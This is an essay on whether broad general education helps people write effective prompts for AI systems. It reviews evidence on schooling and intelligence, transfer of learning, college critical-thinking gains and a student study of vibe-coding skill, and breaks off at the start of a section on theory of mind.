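# Prompting skill and general education: does broad schooling help people tell AI systems what they want?

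## What the claim says and who makes it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing and, more recently, on problems to solve, and use them to build products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A prompt is the text a person gives such a system to say what they want. It may be one line or a long brief for an agent, which is a system that works on an instruction for a while, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and then returns a result.

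Prompting skill is the ability to write and revise prompts so that the output comes closer to what the person wanted. Many people think a good general education provides this skill. They reason that a prompt is a piece of writing, so someone who has spent years explaining things on paper to teachers ought to be good at explaining things to a machine.

Broad general education here means schooling or degree study that is aimed neither at AI nor at the field of the task, so whether a degree counts as general depends on the task. A history degree is general education for someone who wants software, but specialist training for someone who wants a reading list on the Corn Laws. Americans usually call the university version the liberal arts. Lawrence and Spector (2026), in *The Synthesis Is Here*, include the social sciences, mathematics and the physical sciences in the liberal arts, as well as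 literature and philosophy.

### Four links and two comparisons

The claim is a chain, and each link could hold or fail separately:

1. Education raises general skills, such as clear writing, reasoning and some knowledge of many fields.
2. People with more of those skills write better prompts.
3. Better prompts produce better output, by some stated measure of quality.
4. Output that is better by that measure is closer to what the person wanted.

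The fourth link is not true by definition. Researchers who compare outputs need a marking scheme, and a summary can earn full marks for accuracy and organisation but still be useless to the person who asked for it.

Most studies test only one of the links, such as the effect of university on reasoning or the effect of a prompt's wording on an AI system's output. Combining their results takes an argument, which can fail where it connects one link to the next. In particular, the step from the first link to the second assumes that people carry a skill learned in essays over to a quite different setting. Psychologists call this transfer and have often found it hard to produce.

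"Education" also covers two comparisons. One is more schooling against less, such as university graduates against people who left school at sixteen. The other is broad study against specialised study, such as a philosophy graduate against an accounting graduate with as many years of schooling. A result on the first is very weak evidence about the second. If graduates wrote far better prompts than non-graduates, the advantage might be as large for accounting graduates as for philosophy graduates, and it would give nobody a reason to switch to philosophy. Public argument is mostly about the second comparison, because it is mostly about what students should choose to study.

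### One request, written twice

Suppose a school treasurer has a forty-page budget and wants something to hand out to parents. The bare version of the prompt is "Summarise this school budget." A full version might run:

> Summarise the attached school budget for parents, most of whom have never read one. On Thursday they vote on whether to keep the after-school club, so they need to see what it costs and what the school would cut to pay for it. Stay under 300 words so it fits on one side of paper. Leave out the loan schedule and any line that shows an individual staff member's pay.

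The bare version of the prompt will get a competent summary, but probably a generic one. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, explains in One Useful Thing's *A guide to prompting AI (for what it is worth)* that a model tends to give generic results because it continues text along common patterns, and that context and constraints steer it away from those patterns.

Naming the reader in the prompt determines the vocabulary, so a phrase like "restricted reserves" should be explained or cut. The purpose determines which of the forty pages matter, and is probably the most important part of the prompt. Without it, a system might well rank items by size and lead with salaries and heating, and it could leave out the club altogether because the club costs little. The word limit determines how much detail to include. The last instruction deals with a problem that general good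 sense about summaries would not, which is that the line marked "nursing" shows one person's pay when a school has only one nurse.

These details come from different sources. Asking who will read a text, and what for, is a habit that writing teachers try hard to instil, and it is about the best example in support of the education claim. The point about the nurse comes from domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the task's field, in this case how school budgets work and a little about this school. Even the full version is an incomplete request, because the system still has to guess at something the treasurer cares about, such as whether the summary should stay neutral on the vote or mention last year's figures.

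Martin Jones, a professor at Anderson University in South Carolina, similarly compares prompting an AI system to instructing a teaching assistant in a guide to prompt engineering by Fields (2026). A teaching assistant told only to help with some research cannot do much. The assistant needs to know the topic, have some idea of where to look, and know what to exclude, such as articles from before 1990.

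### What advocates say about stating requests

Advocates of the liberal arts wrote a good deal about AI in 2026, but little of it concerned prompts. Arun Gupta, who runs a foundation that recruits people into the public sector, says in CBS News' *Why the liberal arts can help young Americans prepare* (2026) that AI threatens IQ but not emotional intelligence. That is a prediction about which abilities employers will pay for, and it doesn't address how to write a request. An essay in Washington Monthly (2026) directly states the first link in the claim, that a broad education fosters critical thinking, analytical reasoning and communication, among other abilities.

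Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, comes closest to making the whole claim. Fore (2026) quotes her in *Liberal arts degrees have long paid the worst salaries* as saying that people used to operate computers by pressing buttons that did fixed things, but now use natural language, "providing context, expressing intent and thinking critically". She also says that a traditional liberal-arts education is really important for developing critical thinking. She therefore asserts the first link and a good part of the second, but offers no measurements of either.

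At a conference in April 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave young people advice about degrees and careers. He told them to learn which questions are worth asking and to combine insights from many disciplines (Fortune, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) returned to those remarks in September in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*. Clark credits his literature degree with teaching him history and the stories people tell about the future, which he has found relevant to AI.

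Clark's advice on requests comes from an interview with Ezra Klein, also released as Hard Fork's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026). Clark wanted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a predator-prey simulation. He first described it in a paragraph of careless prose, and the result was full of bugs. Then he asked Claude to interview him about the software and turn his answers into a specification. He gave that to Claude Code, and the new program worked very well. He thinks people go wrong by treating the agent as a knowledgeable colleague when it is more like an "extremely literal person" at the other end of an internet connection, so a request has to include everything that matters.

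The story supports the third link, since by Clark's account the same person with the same goal got a much better program from a more detailed brief. It gives less support to the second, because the literature graduate wrote the bad prompt. He got to the better brief by answering questions from the AI system, and anyone who thinks to ask for such an interview can have one. His education may have helped him answer the questions well, or think of asking for them, but he doesn't say so there.

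In *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, Nils Gilman argues for breadth over specialisation, across the natural sciences as well as the humanities. He says only a little about making requests to AI systems. He expects people to stop typing and steer systems by voice, with "high-level conceptual direction", because models are getting better at understanding context and intent. If he is right, careful phrasing should matter less. He values the liberal arts mainly for what happens after the request, when someone has to look over a hundred AI-generated options and see which connections matter.

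Lawrence and Spector are mostly concerned with what happens before someone writes a prompt. They quote the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who joked in 2024 that the broadest problem in many uses of AI is no longer engineering a solution but "deciding what the solution should be". They believe a liberal arts education cultivates the critical thinking and communication people need to direct technology. But deciding what to want and writing it down are separate skills, and a person can be good at only one of them. The treasurer might have thought hard about what parents deserve to know and still have typed the bare prompt.

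### The sceptics of 2023

Three years earlier, several writers had argued that the skill of writing prompts would not last. In his 2023 guide, Mollick called being good at prompting "a temporary state of affairs". He wrote that models were already good at working out what people meant and were improving. He told GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to act as a genius writer, a great writer or simply a writer, and asked his Twitter followers to judge the results. Calling the model a great or genius writer did not seem to help, though he said the poll was unscientific. He recommended iteration, which means asking for something, looking at the result and asking for changes.

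Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, published "AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future" in June 2023. In a later piece, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, he argues that models were getting better at understanding intent and had begun to write prompts themselves, with ChatGPT turning a very basic request into an elaborate prompt for an image generator. He sees the lasting skill as problem formulation, which means finding the real problem, breaking it into parts, looking at it from another angle, and setting the limits a solution must meet. For example, a company whose sales have dipped should find out whether a competitor has arrived or the product has a flaw before it asks for advertisements.

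An article on AIhub (2023) likewise called formal training in prompts "a bit pointless for most people", because techniques made for one model might not work on later ones. But the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *In defense of prompt engineering*, rejected the argument that better models would soon make the skill obsolete.

These sceptics and the advocates of 2026 disagree less than they seem to. Mollick's guide dismisses secret formulas but recommends context, constraints and step-by-step instructions. Acar's "constraint design" covers the target audience and budget of a marketing campaign, which are much like the reader and word limit in the school example. The sceptics expected the choice of words to become less important. Swapping "summarise" for "give a digest of" changes the wording, whereas telling the system that parents will vote on Thursday changes the content. However well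 a model reads, it can't find a missing fact in the prompt, so it has to ask, look the fact up or guess. How much wording still matters with stronger models is a question for experiments. Mollick, at least, sees no conflict with general education. Fore quotes him in 2026 saying that a liberal-arts education "matters more than ever", as insurance against an uncertain job market.

Sean Goedecke, a programmer, raises a different challenge in *LLMs reward expertise* (2026). He thinks the most important prompting skill is expertise in the field of the request. His example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Tao's messages are short. He picks the useful idea out of a long reply, says when something looks more complicated than he had hoped, and almost never follows the model's suggestions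 about what to do next. Goedecke says he could not have reached the same result with any amount of computing, because he doesn't understand the mathematics. He adds that language models turn everybody into a generalist, which, if true, makes knowing a little about many things less valuable. His argument bears on whether study should be broad or specialised, but not on whether more schooling is better than less. Tao's short messages are also a reason not to assume that long prompts are good ones.

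The job market offers weak evidence. In May 2023 the World Economic Forum's *Q&A with Albert Phelps* (2023) featured a man who had worked full-time as a prompt engineer at the consultancy Accenture since October 2021. By 2026 Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, was telling Fields that people with only that title are now rather rare, though plenty do the work under names such as "AI agent engineer" or "data analyst". The title could have faded because the skill stopped mattering, or because so many jobs came to need the skill that a separate title no longer made sense. White takes the second view and expects the skill to become as basic as reading and writing.

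### Why testimony is not enough

Most of the statements above are weak evidence, even though they come from intelligent people with relevant experience. Reporters interview the literature graduate who co-founded an AI company, but not the thousands of others who didn't. We can't know what prompts Clark would have written with a chemistry degree. Even his two attempts at the simulation differed in more than the prompt, since by the second he had seen what went wrong in the first. Several speakers also have a stake in the answer. Lawrence heads Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honour society that publishes the magazine his essay appeared in, and Gilman says openly that he is making a case for his own profession, history. These problems don't make the statements wrong, but testing them requires comparisons between people, which researchers describe using a few statistical terms.

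A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. It does not show why they do. People who get more schooling differed from others beforehand, for example in family income and test scores. This problem, called selection, can produce a correlation between schooling and good prompts even if schooling contributes nothing.

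The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average. Researchers use it as a common unit for effects on different tests. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a person from the exact middle of the group to ahead of about 58 per cent of it.

Random assignment means letting chance decide who gets a treatment, such as a course in prompting. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. When treatment was not assigned by chance, researchers can use statistical control instead, comparing people who match on other recorded traits, such as graduates and non-graduates with the same test scores at fifteen. This method accounts only for traits that were measured well.

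The four links need separate attention because respectable effects at each one can combine into a small overall effect. Suppose that at each link, a one standard deviation increase in the first factor raises the next by half a standard deviation. If education works only through this chain, the effects multiply, and an extra standard deviation of education moves the final result by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations. A study of a few hundred people would probably not detect an effect that small. These figures are invented, and education might also help in other ways, for instance by making people quicker to notice a bad answer and ask again.

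## Does general education build skills that carry over to prompting?

Psychologists and economists have long studied how education affects general skills, and the literature is large. Nearly all of it concerns scores on tests of reasoning, memory and knowledge, not how clearly people give instructions. The main obstacle to measuring the effect of schooling is selection, since children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer.

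### What a year of schooling does to test scores

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from studies covering 615,812 people. They included only studies that had a way to separate the effect of schooling from selection, and they converted every result into IQ points per extra year of education. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

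Eleven of the studies used changes in the law, mostly to the school-leaving age. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities made the change at different times, so one boy might have to stay in school while a similar boy of the same age in another municipality could leave. Brinch and Galloway used young men's later scores on a test at entry to military service. The effect of an extra year is the average rise in scores divided by the average rise in schooling. If a reform raises average schooling by half a year, since many pupils would have stayed on anyway, and raises average scores by one point, a full extra year is worth two points. The estimate for Norway was about 3.7 points per year, and the average across studies of this kind was 2.06 points, or 0.14 standard deviations.

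That division is valid only if the reform changed scores solely through extra schooling. If a municipality also hired better teachers that year, the estimate includes their effect. The estimate also applies to pupils who would otherwise have left at the first opportunity, and a degree may have quite a different effect on someone who was always going to stay until eighteen.

Ten other studies used the birthday cutoff for starting school. A child born just before the cutoff starts a year earlier than one born just after it, so at ten they are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of lessons. Few children are born that close to the cutoff, so researchers draw a line through scores by age within each grade, extend the lines to the cutoff, and measure the gap between them. Cahan and Cohen did this with over 12,000 Israeli children and found that a year of school raised scores about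 twice as much as a year of growing older.

The cutoff studies found an average gain of 5.23 points a year, or 0.35 standard deviations. This is the largest figure but probably the least useful for adults. Nearly half the tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic, and the effect on those was 6.23 points, against 3.84 on the rest. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study that had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

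The remaining studies statistically controlled for a test score from earlier in life. In these studies, an extra year of education was associated with a score 1.20 points, or 0.08 standard deviations, higher. They are the most relevant to university, but their method is the easiest to doubt because one test is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose two girls both score 110 at age eleven, and only one goes to university. She probably got there partly because she was abler than her score suggested. If she outscores the other at forty, researchers using this method would attribute the difference to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) allows for this noise and reports a smaller effect of higher education.

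Genetic data, like the pooled estimates, suggest that schooling raises intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* treats gene variants associated with longer schooling as if they were randomly assigned, and estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations per extra year. It also reports that intelligence affects how long people stay in school, so both selection and a real effect of schooling seem to be present. The method fails if the variants affect intelligence by some route other than schooling, which is hard to rule out.

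There is good evidence that schooling raises test scores, and weaker evidence that university does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether the gains were in general ability or in particular skills. An earlier study, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015), examined that question using data on 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at 70. The results were consistent with education improving specific skills directly, rather than through an increase in general ability. If this is right, schooling will help with prompting only if prompting uses some of the particular skills that schools improve.

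### What college adds, and whether the subject matters

Universities usually promise to improve critical thinking rather than IQ. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) combined 71 research reports from a 48-year period. Its main estimate, as summarised in the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015), is that four years of college would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd. On a bell curve, that is a gain of about 0.58 standard deviations. More recent studies found smaller gains. Extra teaching aimed at critical thinking did not increase the gains in the long run, and nursing students, whose programmes stress critical thinking, gained no more than others.

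The estimate may overstate college's effect. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), a review on a psychiatrist's blog, objects that most studies in this field test students when they arrive and again when they leave, without a comparison group of people who went to work instead. Some of the improvement may occur in anyone between eighteen and twenty-two. The review puts the improvement over the first two years at only 0.18 standard deviations.

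The CLA+ test is closer to prompting than an IQ test is, because it covers written communication as well as critical thinking and problem solving. The OECD analysed results from over 120,000 students who took it between 2015 and 2020. With six countries weighted equally, students entering a first degree averaged 1,086 and those finishing one averaged 1,097, which the OECD reports as an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) notes from the same report that 58 per cent of entering students were in the two lowest levels, compared with 47 per cent of finishing students.

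Students who drop out never take the exit test, which should make the difference look larger than it is. But final-year students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count towards their degree, which would make it look smaller. The estimates of 0.58 and 0.10 are far apart, so the safest conclusion is that college makes some difference to these skills, but perhaps not a large one.

Evidence comparing broad and specialised study is even thinner. Huber and Kuncel's findings on differences between majors were inconclusive. According to Slate Star Codex, the liberal arts, including science, seem to do better than occupational courses.

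The Wabash National Study of Liberal Arts Education, which began in 2006, is the best-known attempt at a direct comparison. Preliminary results in ACT's *Do students change after four years of college?* covered 2,200 students at 17 American colleges and universities. Researchers tested students on arrival and again later. They controlled for admission-test scores, parents' education, motivation and each student's starting score on the skill being tested (Pascarella and Blaich, 2013, *Lessons from the Wabash National Study of Liberal Arts Education*). The first-year data gave no evidence that students at liberal arts colleges gained more in critical thinking than students at research universities or regional institutions. Students who received clear and well-organised teaching did tend to gain more.

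This comparison is less informative about what to study than it sounds, because it is between kinds of college, and students at both liberal arts colleges and research universities can major in economics or philosophy. The researchers also controlled for the student's major or coursework, which removes much of the difference that a philosophy graduate would want to credit to their major.

### Why skills often stay where people learned them

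Around 1900, many teachers believed that studying a hard subject such as Latin strengthened the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea on small skills. They had people practise estimating the areas of paper shapes, telling them the true area after each guess. People improved, but much of the improvement did not carry over to other shapes. They also had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on words with other features. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements".

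*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a chapter in a book on transfer in writing, describes how Thorndike later applied this to Latin. He thought Latin helped people learn French, but only because many of the same facts come up in both.

In a more encouraging experiment from 1908, Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target appeared to be in the wrong place. Judd explained refraction to half of the boys. This made no real difference at first, but when he changed the depth of the water, the boys who had heard the explanation did considerably better than the others. So a principle can carry over to a new situation where a practised movement does not, provided people also get some practice.

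People often fail to notice that a principle they have learned applies to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak had people memorise a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. They then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 20 per cent solved the problem unaided, but 92 per cent did when the experimenters hinted that an earlier story might help.

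*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into three steps in which a person recognises that something they know is relevant, recalls it accurately, and applies it to the new case. Most people in the tumour experiment failed at the first step. The treasurer with the school budget could fail there too. She may know how to explain a budget to parents but not recognise that a prompt is also a place to explain things.

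How well people use a skill also depends on the setting. In Brazil, Carraher and colleagues tested young people whose work on the street involved quick mental arithmetic. They correctly solved 98 per cent of the problems that came up on the street and 36 per cent of similar problems in a laboratory.

Cognitive training, which uses tasks such as memory exercises to try to improve thinking in general, has produced the most discouraging results. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala and colleagues (2019) found that its average effect on skills unlike those practised, known as far transfer, was zero after they accounted for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. Gobet and Sala repeat that conclusion in *Cognitive Training*. But these exercises are a poor proxy for a degree. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, reports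 small to medium far transfer from one- or two-semester courses in subjects such as statistics and decision-making.

### Where prompting sits

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that psychologists had disagreed about far transfer for a century because they meant different things by "far". They described nine dimensions on which cases of transfer vary. Didau explains in *The trouble with transfer* (2016) that three of these concern what has to carry over and six concern the difference between the old setting and the new one.

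The table shows where one case falls on each dimension. The school treasurer wrote history essays at university fifteen years ago and now wants an AI system to summarise the budget for parents.

| Dimension | From the essay to the prompt | How hard or how far |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A general principle, such as "tell readers what they need and can't know", more than a fixed procedure | Hard to practise by rote, but widely usable |
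| Change in performance | A different approach, such as deciding to state the purpose, more than faster or tidier writing | Hard |
| Memory demands | Nobody reminds her that what she learned from essays applies | Hard |
| Knowledge domain | History to school finance | Far |
| Physical context | University library to school office | Fairly far |
| Time | Fifteen years | Far |
| Function | Earning a mark to getting a usable handout | Far |
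| Social context | Working alone in both | Near |
| Modality | Typed prose in both | Near |

The distance of transfer would differ for other people. For a history student who asks for help with this week's reading, the transfer is near on almost every dimension. If Gilman is right that people will soon speak to these systems instead of typing, the transfer will become a little farther in modality for everyone.

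Advocates who call a prompt "just a piece of writing" are relying on modality, where schoolwork and prompting match very well. The two match much less well in function, and prompting makes the kind of memory demands that most people in the tumour experiment failed to meet. Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to look for a single effect size for far transfer, so the null result for cognitive training can't simply be applied to prompting. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and none either way under many others.

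### The case for carry-over

Vocabulary is the most straightforward candidate. Someone who took one statistics course can ask for the median salary instead of the mean when two very large salaries would skew the mean. Someone who took art history can ask for a woodcut and get something close to what they pictured. This fits even Thorndike's strict theory, since the same words occur in the lecture and in the prompt. Vocabulary is also the clearest benefit of breadth, because a person who has studied six fields a little can name more of the things they might want. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes training specific knowledge and procedures as the main purpose of schooling, so students should at least learn the vocabulary.

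Writing practice may help people write for a reader who lacks their context, which most writers find difficult. A teacher who writes "which treaty?" in the margin of an essay shows the student what a reader doesn't know. Students who write history essays, lab reports and philosophy papers get that lesson in several forms, which ought to help them apply it elsewhere. When Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories from different fields instead of one, the share who solved a problem about treating a tumour without a hint more than doubled. However, people did best when they compared the examples and worked out the common principle, and few universities ask students to make such comparisons between lab reports and history essays.

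Some direct evidence shows that people can learn to break up a problem before attempting it. Alan Schoenfeld taught students general strategies for mathematical problems and how to check whether an approach was working. Before the course, 60 per cent jumped into one approach and pursued it regardless, and afterwards 20 per cent did. The same habit would help someone about to give an AI agent a vague brief. But Schoenfeld's students were doing mathematics, so the result does not show that they would behave differently with an AI system.

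### The case against

Selection could explain much of what people notice about educated prompt-writers. Even where schooling improves a skill, research on transfer gives little reason to expect people to apply it spontaneously in a new setting years later. According to *Transfer*, prior knowledge makes it easier to see that two situations are alike, but only if it is knowledge of the subject in question. This supports Goedecke's view that expertise in the field of the request matters most. A historian would readily see what is missing from a request about the Corn Laws but might see nothing wrong with a very poor request for software.

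School essays also reward students for displaying what they know, often at a required length and in a formal style. Students write for a teacher who set the question and usually knows the answer, so they don't need to say what the essay is for or who will read it. The treasurer has to supply facts that only she has, and she gains nothing by showing off. Years of writing essays could even teach her to pad. This objection is weaker for courses that set practical writing, such as instructions for an experiment that another student must then carry out, which suggests that the kind of writing a course demands may matter more than the name of the degree.

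### What each case predicts

If skills from schooling carry over to prompting, people with more schooling should get better output than people with less schooling who had the same earlier test scores. If selection explains the difference, most of the advantage should disappear in that comparison. The scores have to come from before the extra schooling, because education might help people prompt by improving their writing, and matching people on how well they write today would hide that effect.

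If general skills carry over to prompting, they should help most on tasks outside everyone's field, where nobody can rely on domain knowledge. If they don't, people should do well in their own field and about equally badly elsewhere. If essay-writing helps, graduates' prompts should also mention the reader, the purpose and the limits more often than other people's do. Prompts that are longer and more polished but have the same gaps would be evidence that it doesn't help.

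A useful experiment would test the effect of a one-line reminder to state the reader and the purpose. If educated people already do this, the reminder should mostly help everyone else and narrow the gap between the two groups. If educated people have the skill but don't notice that it applies, as in the tumour experiment, the reminder should help them more than others. If schooling gives them no relevant skill, both groups should benefit about equally.

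An optimist about broad education would predict that a philosophy graduate will do better than an accounting graduate across a mix of unfamiliar tasks. Huber and Kuncel's inconclusive result on majors is a reason to expect any such advantage to be small.

A study of sixty people that finds no advantage for graduates is only weak evidence that none exists, because small effects take large samples to detect. If college adds 0.58 standard deviations of critical thinking, and this improves the quality of people's results with AI by half as much (0.29 standard deviations), a study would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were 0.10 standard deviations, it would need about 1,600 in each group.

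## Studies of which skills predict good results with AI

One way to find out who gets good results from an AI system is to test people's abilities, give everyone the same system and task, and see which test scores go with the best output. Earlier studies mostly observed people having trouble. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined how people without expertise in AI tried to write prompts for a chatbot. According to a summary on the blog Chuniversiteit, they tried one fix after another without fully understanding what had gone wrong, and none of them used a software feature for testing prompts systematically. Some who had programmed before worried about whether their prompts would work more generally. This hints that technical training helps, although that concern doesn't necessarily lead to better prompts.

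### A hundred students build small applications

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, measured the abilities first. "Vibe coding" is slang for making software by describing it to an AI agent and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. They recruited 100 students in Zurich with advanced English who had all taken an introductory computer science course and used language models for programming.

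The writing test gave students 20 minutes to explain a technical concept from their studies, in 300 to 450 words, to a college-educated adult who was not an expert. This is close to the skill that advocates of general education have in mind, since the writer has to work out what the reader doesn't know. But only a fifth of the marks depended on how well the text suited its reader. The rest were for paragraphs, sentences, the flow between sentences, and vocabulary and grammar.

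The computer science test had twelve questions on definitions, following a program by hand and completing unfinished code. It used a simplified notation so that nobody gained from knowing a particular programming language. The reasoning test had sixteen puzzles, including letter series, visual patterns and rotated three-dimensional shapes.

Each student then had to make three applications. Two of them, a meal planner and a tool for scheduling courses and exams, came from ideas that eight outside experts had proposed and rated. The researchers designed the third, a toy application whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. Students explored a working example of each application, then prompted an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to copy it or add features to it. They never saw any code, and they got no written description because they could have pasted it into the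 chat. One researcher scored each feature of the finished applications without knowing who had made them, and the average score was about 0.45 out of 1.

This design makes it unusually clear what the person wanted, since the example on the screen was the goal. No student had to decide what the software should do, which Acar and Norvig consider the most important part of the job.

### How strongly each skill predicted the result

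All three tests predicted the application scores to some extent.

| Test | Correlation with application score | Correlation with reasoning held constant | Variance explained beyond the other skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 | 12.5% (beyond writing) |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | n/a | n/a |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.9% (beyond computer science) |

The fall in the correlation between writing and application scores, from 0.29 to 0.19 after accounting for reasoning, matters most for the education claim. Students who wrote well also tended to reason well (the two tests correlated at 0.37), and reasoning correlated with application scores at 0.35. If writing were only a sign of good reasoning, its correlation with application scores would be the product of those two figures, about 0.13. Subtracting this from 0.29 leaves 0.16, and correcting for the variation that reasoning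 already accounts for raises the result to 0.19.

If writing made no difference among people who reason equally well, chance would still produce a figure at least that far from zero about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.066), which is above the conventional threshold of 5 in 100. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.01 to 0.39, so writing might contribute nothing or as much as computer science appears to. The result therefore doesn't show that writing is unimportant once reasoning is taken into account.

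Measurement error makes the comparison less certain. The reasoning test was the least consistent measure, and holding a noisy score constant removes too little of reasoning's influence, as with the two girls who both scored 110 at age eleven. The true figure for writing could therefore be lower than 0.19. But the two essay markers agreed less than the researchers had planned for, even after rechecking their marks, and noise in the essay scores would make writing look less important than it is.

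The last column of the table concerns variance, a measure of how much scores differ between people. Computer science alone accounted for 15.0% of the variance in application scores, writing alone for 8.3%, and the two together for 20.8%. Adding computer science to writing raised the share by 12.5 percentage points, and adding writing to computer science raised it by 5.9.

That makes computer science look about twice as important as writing, but variance is a squared quantity, which exaggerates the ratio. In the same model, a student one standard deviation better at computer science scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on the applications, compared with 0.24 for writing. The confidence intervals for these figures overlap a lot, so writing could be the stronger predictor. The model also leaves out reasoning, and the two skills, as the tests measured them, left almost four fifths of the variation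 between students unexplained.

The students never saw the code, so knowing computer science could not have helped them by letting them repair it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them vocabulary for describing software. In ordinary use, people can often read and edit the code too, so the researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound on the value of computer science.

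### From good essays to good prompts

The researchers also tested whether better essay-writers wrote better prompts, since a correlation between essay marks and finished software doesn't show this. An expert who did not know the students' essay marks or results graded their prompts for coherence, clarity and a suitable level of complexity. Students with higher essay marks tended to write better prompts (a correlation of 0.35), and students with better prompts tended to produce better applications (0.48).

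The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two things runs through a third. When essay quality was one standard deviation higher, prompt quality was 0.35 standard deviations higher on average. Among students with equal essay marks, when prompt quality was one standard deviation higher, application quality was 0.43 standard deviations higher on average. The product of these two figures, 0.15, is the part of the association between essay and application quality that runs through prompt quality. It is about half of the total, and the other half was too small to distinguish from zero.

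These are real figures for the second and third links in the chain, for which section one used invented ones. They support the education claim more directly than anything in the research on schooling, but they could be inflated for two reasons. First, they don't control for reasoning ability, so quick thinkers may simply have written better essays, prompts and software. Second, the expert graded each student's whole series of prompts for an application. A student whose application kept breaking would send many hurried repair requests, so bad results could lower the prompt grade, just as bad prompts could lead to bad results.

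Measuring vocabulary by computer avoids relying on the expert's judgement. Students who used more varied words in their prompts tended to get better applications, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34 for two measures of variety designed not to reward length. These students might have had larger vocabularies, or they might have mentioned more of the application's features.

Contrary to Thorgeirsson and colleagues' prediction, the correlation with writing was not highest for the toy application. It was 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the practical task that involved adding features and 0.15 for the one that involved copying. They had expected writing to matter most for the toy application because an agent can infer much of what a meal planner should contain but little from meaningless labels, so the student has to describe every feature. With 100 students, each correlation is uncertain by about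 0.2 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that good writers do better because they supply what the system can't guess. The marking scheme may be part of the reason. *Substance Beats Style* (2024), which examined beginners' prompts for code, attributes their failures more to missing information than to wording, and most of the essay marks were for wording and organisation. A test of whether students tell a reader everything the reader needs might have better predicted how well they did on the toy application.

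The order of the session provides a small test of transfer. Half of the students took the tests first, so they had just explained something to a non-expert when they began prompting. They did no better than the others, averaging 0.446 against 0.448. This resembles Gick and Holyoak's experiment without the hint, because the students had just practised a relevant skill but nobody told them it was relevant.

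Students who reported heavier use of language models got worse results (a correlation of −0.26). They also wrote worse essays (−0.28), though their computer science scores were no different. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken people's ability to express themselves, that weak writers may turn to AI more often, or both. One survey can't separate these explanations. But if people learned prompting mainly through practice, the heavier users should have done better, and there was no sign that they did.

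### Why a student sample can't show what education does

Everyone in the Zurich sample was at university, so the study compares well-educated people only with each other, not with people who left school at sixteen. The correlation of 0.29 also doesn't show whether university taught the participants to write or admitted people who already could.

The sample could also understate how much writing matters in the wider population. Universities select students partly on how well they read, write and reason, so the weakest writers were missing. Correlations usually shrink when the range of ability is narrow. Height, for example, would predict success at basketball less well among professional players than among people in general.

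Controlling for reasoning ability is the natural way to test whether writing skill helps on its own. But it would hide any benefit of schooling that comes through better reasoning, just as matching people on how well they write today would hide any benefit that comes through better writing.

College might improve people's results with AI only slightly by making them better writers. Suppose four years of college improved writing by 0.58 standard deviations, the larger of the estimates for critical thinking, and that the 0.15 from the mediation analysis reflected cause and effect. By this rough calculation, college would improve the applications by about 0.09 standard deviations through better prompts, which only a very large study could detect. Trials that compare people with more and less schooling measure the total effect of schooling, including any part that doesn't come from better writing.

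### Working out what the system knows

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied a more social skill called "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. (This is Ben Weidmann, not the Theo Weidmann of the Zurich study.) It plausibly helps people write good prompts, since the treasurer has to realise that the system hasn't been told about Thursday's vote.

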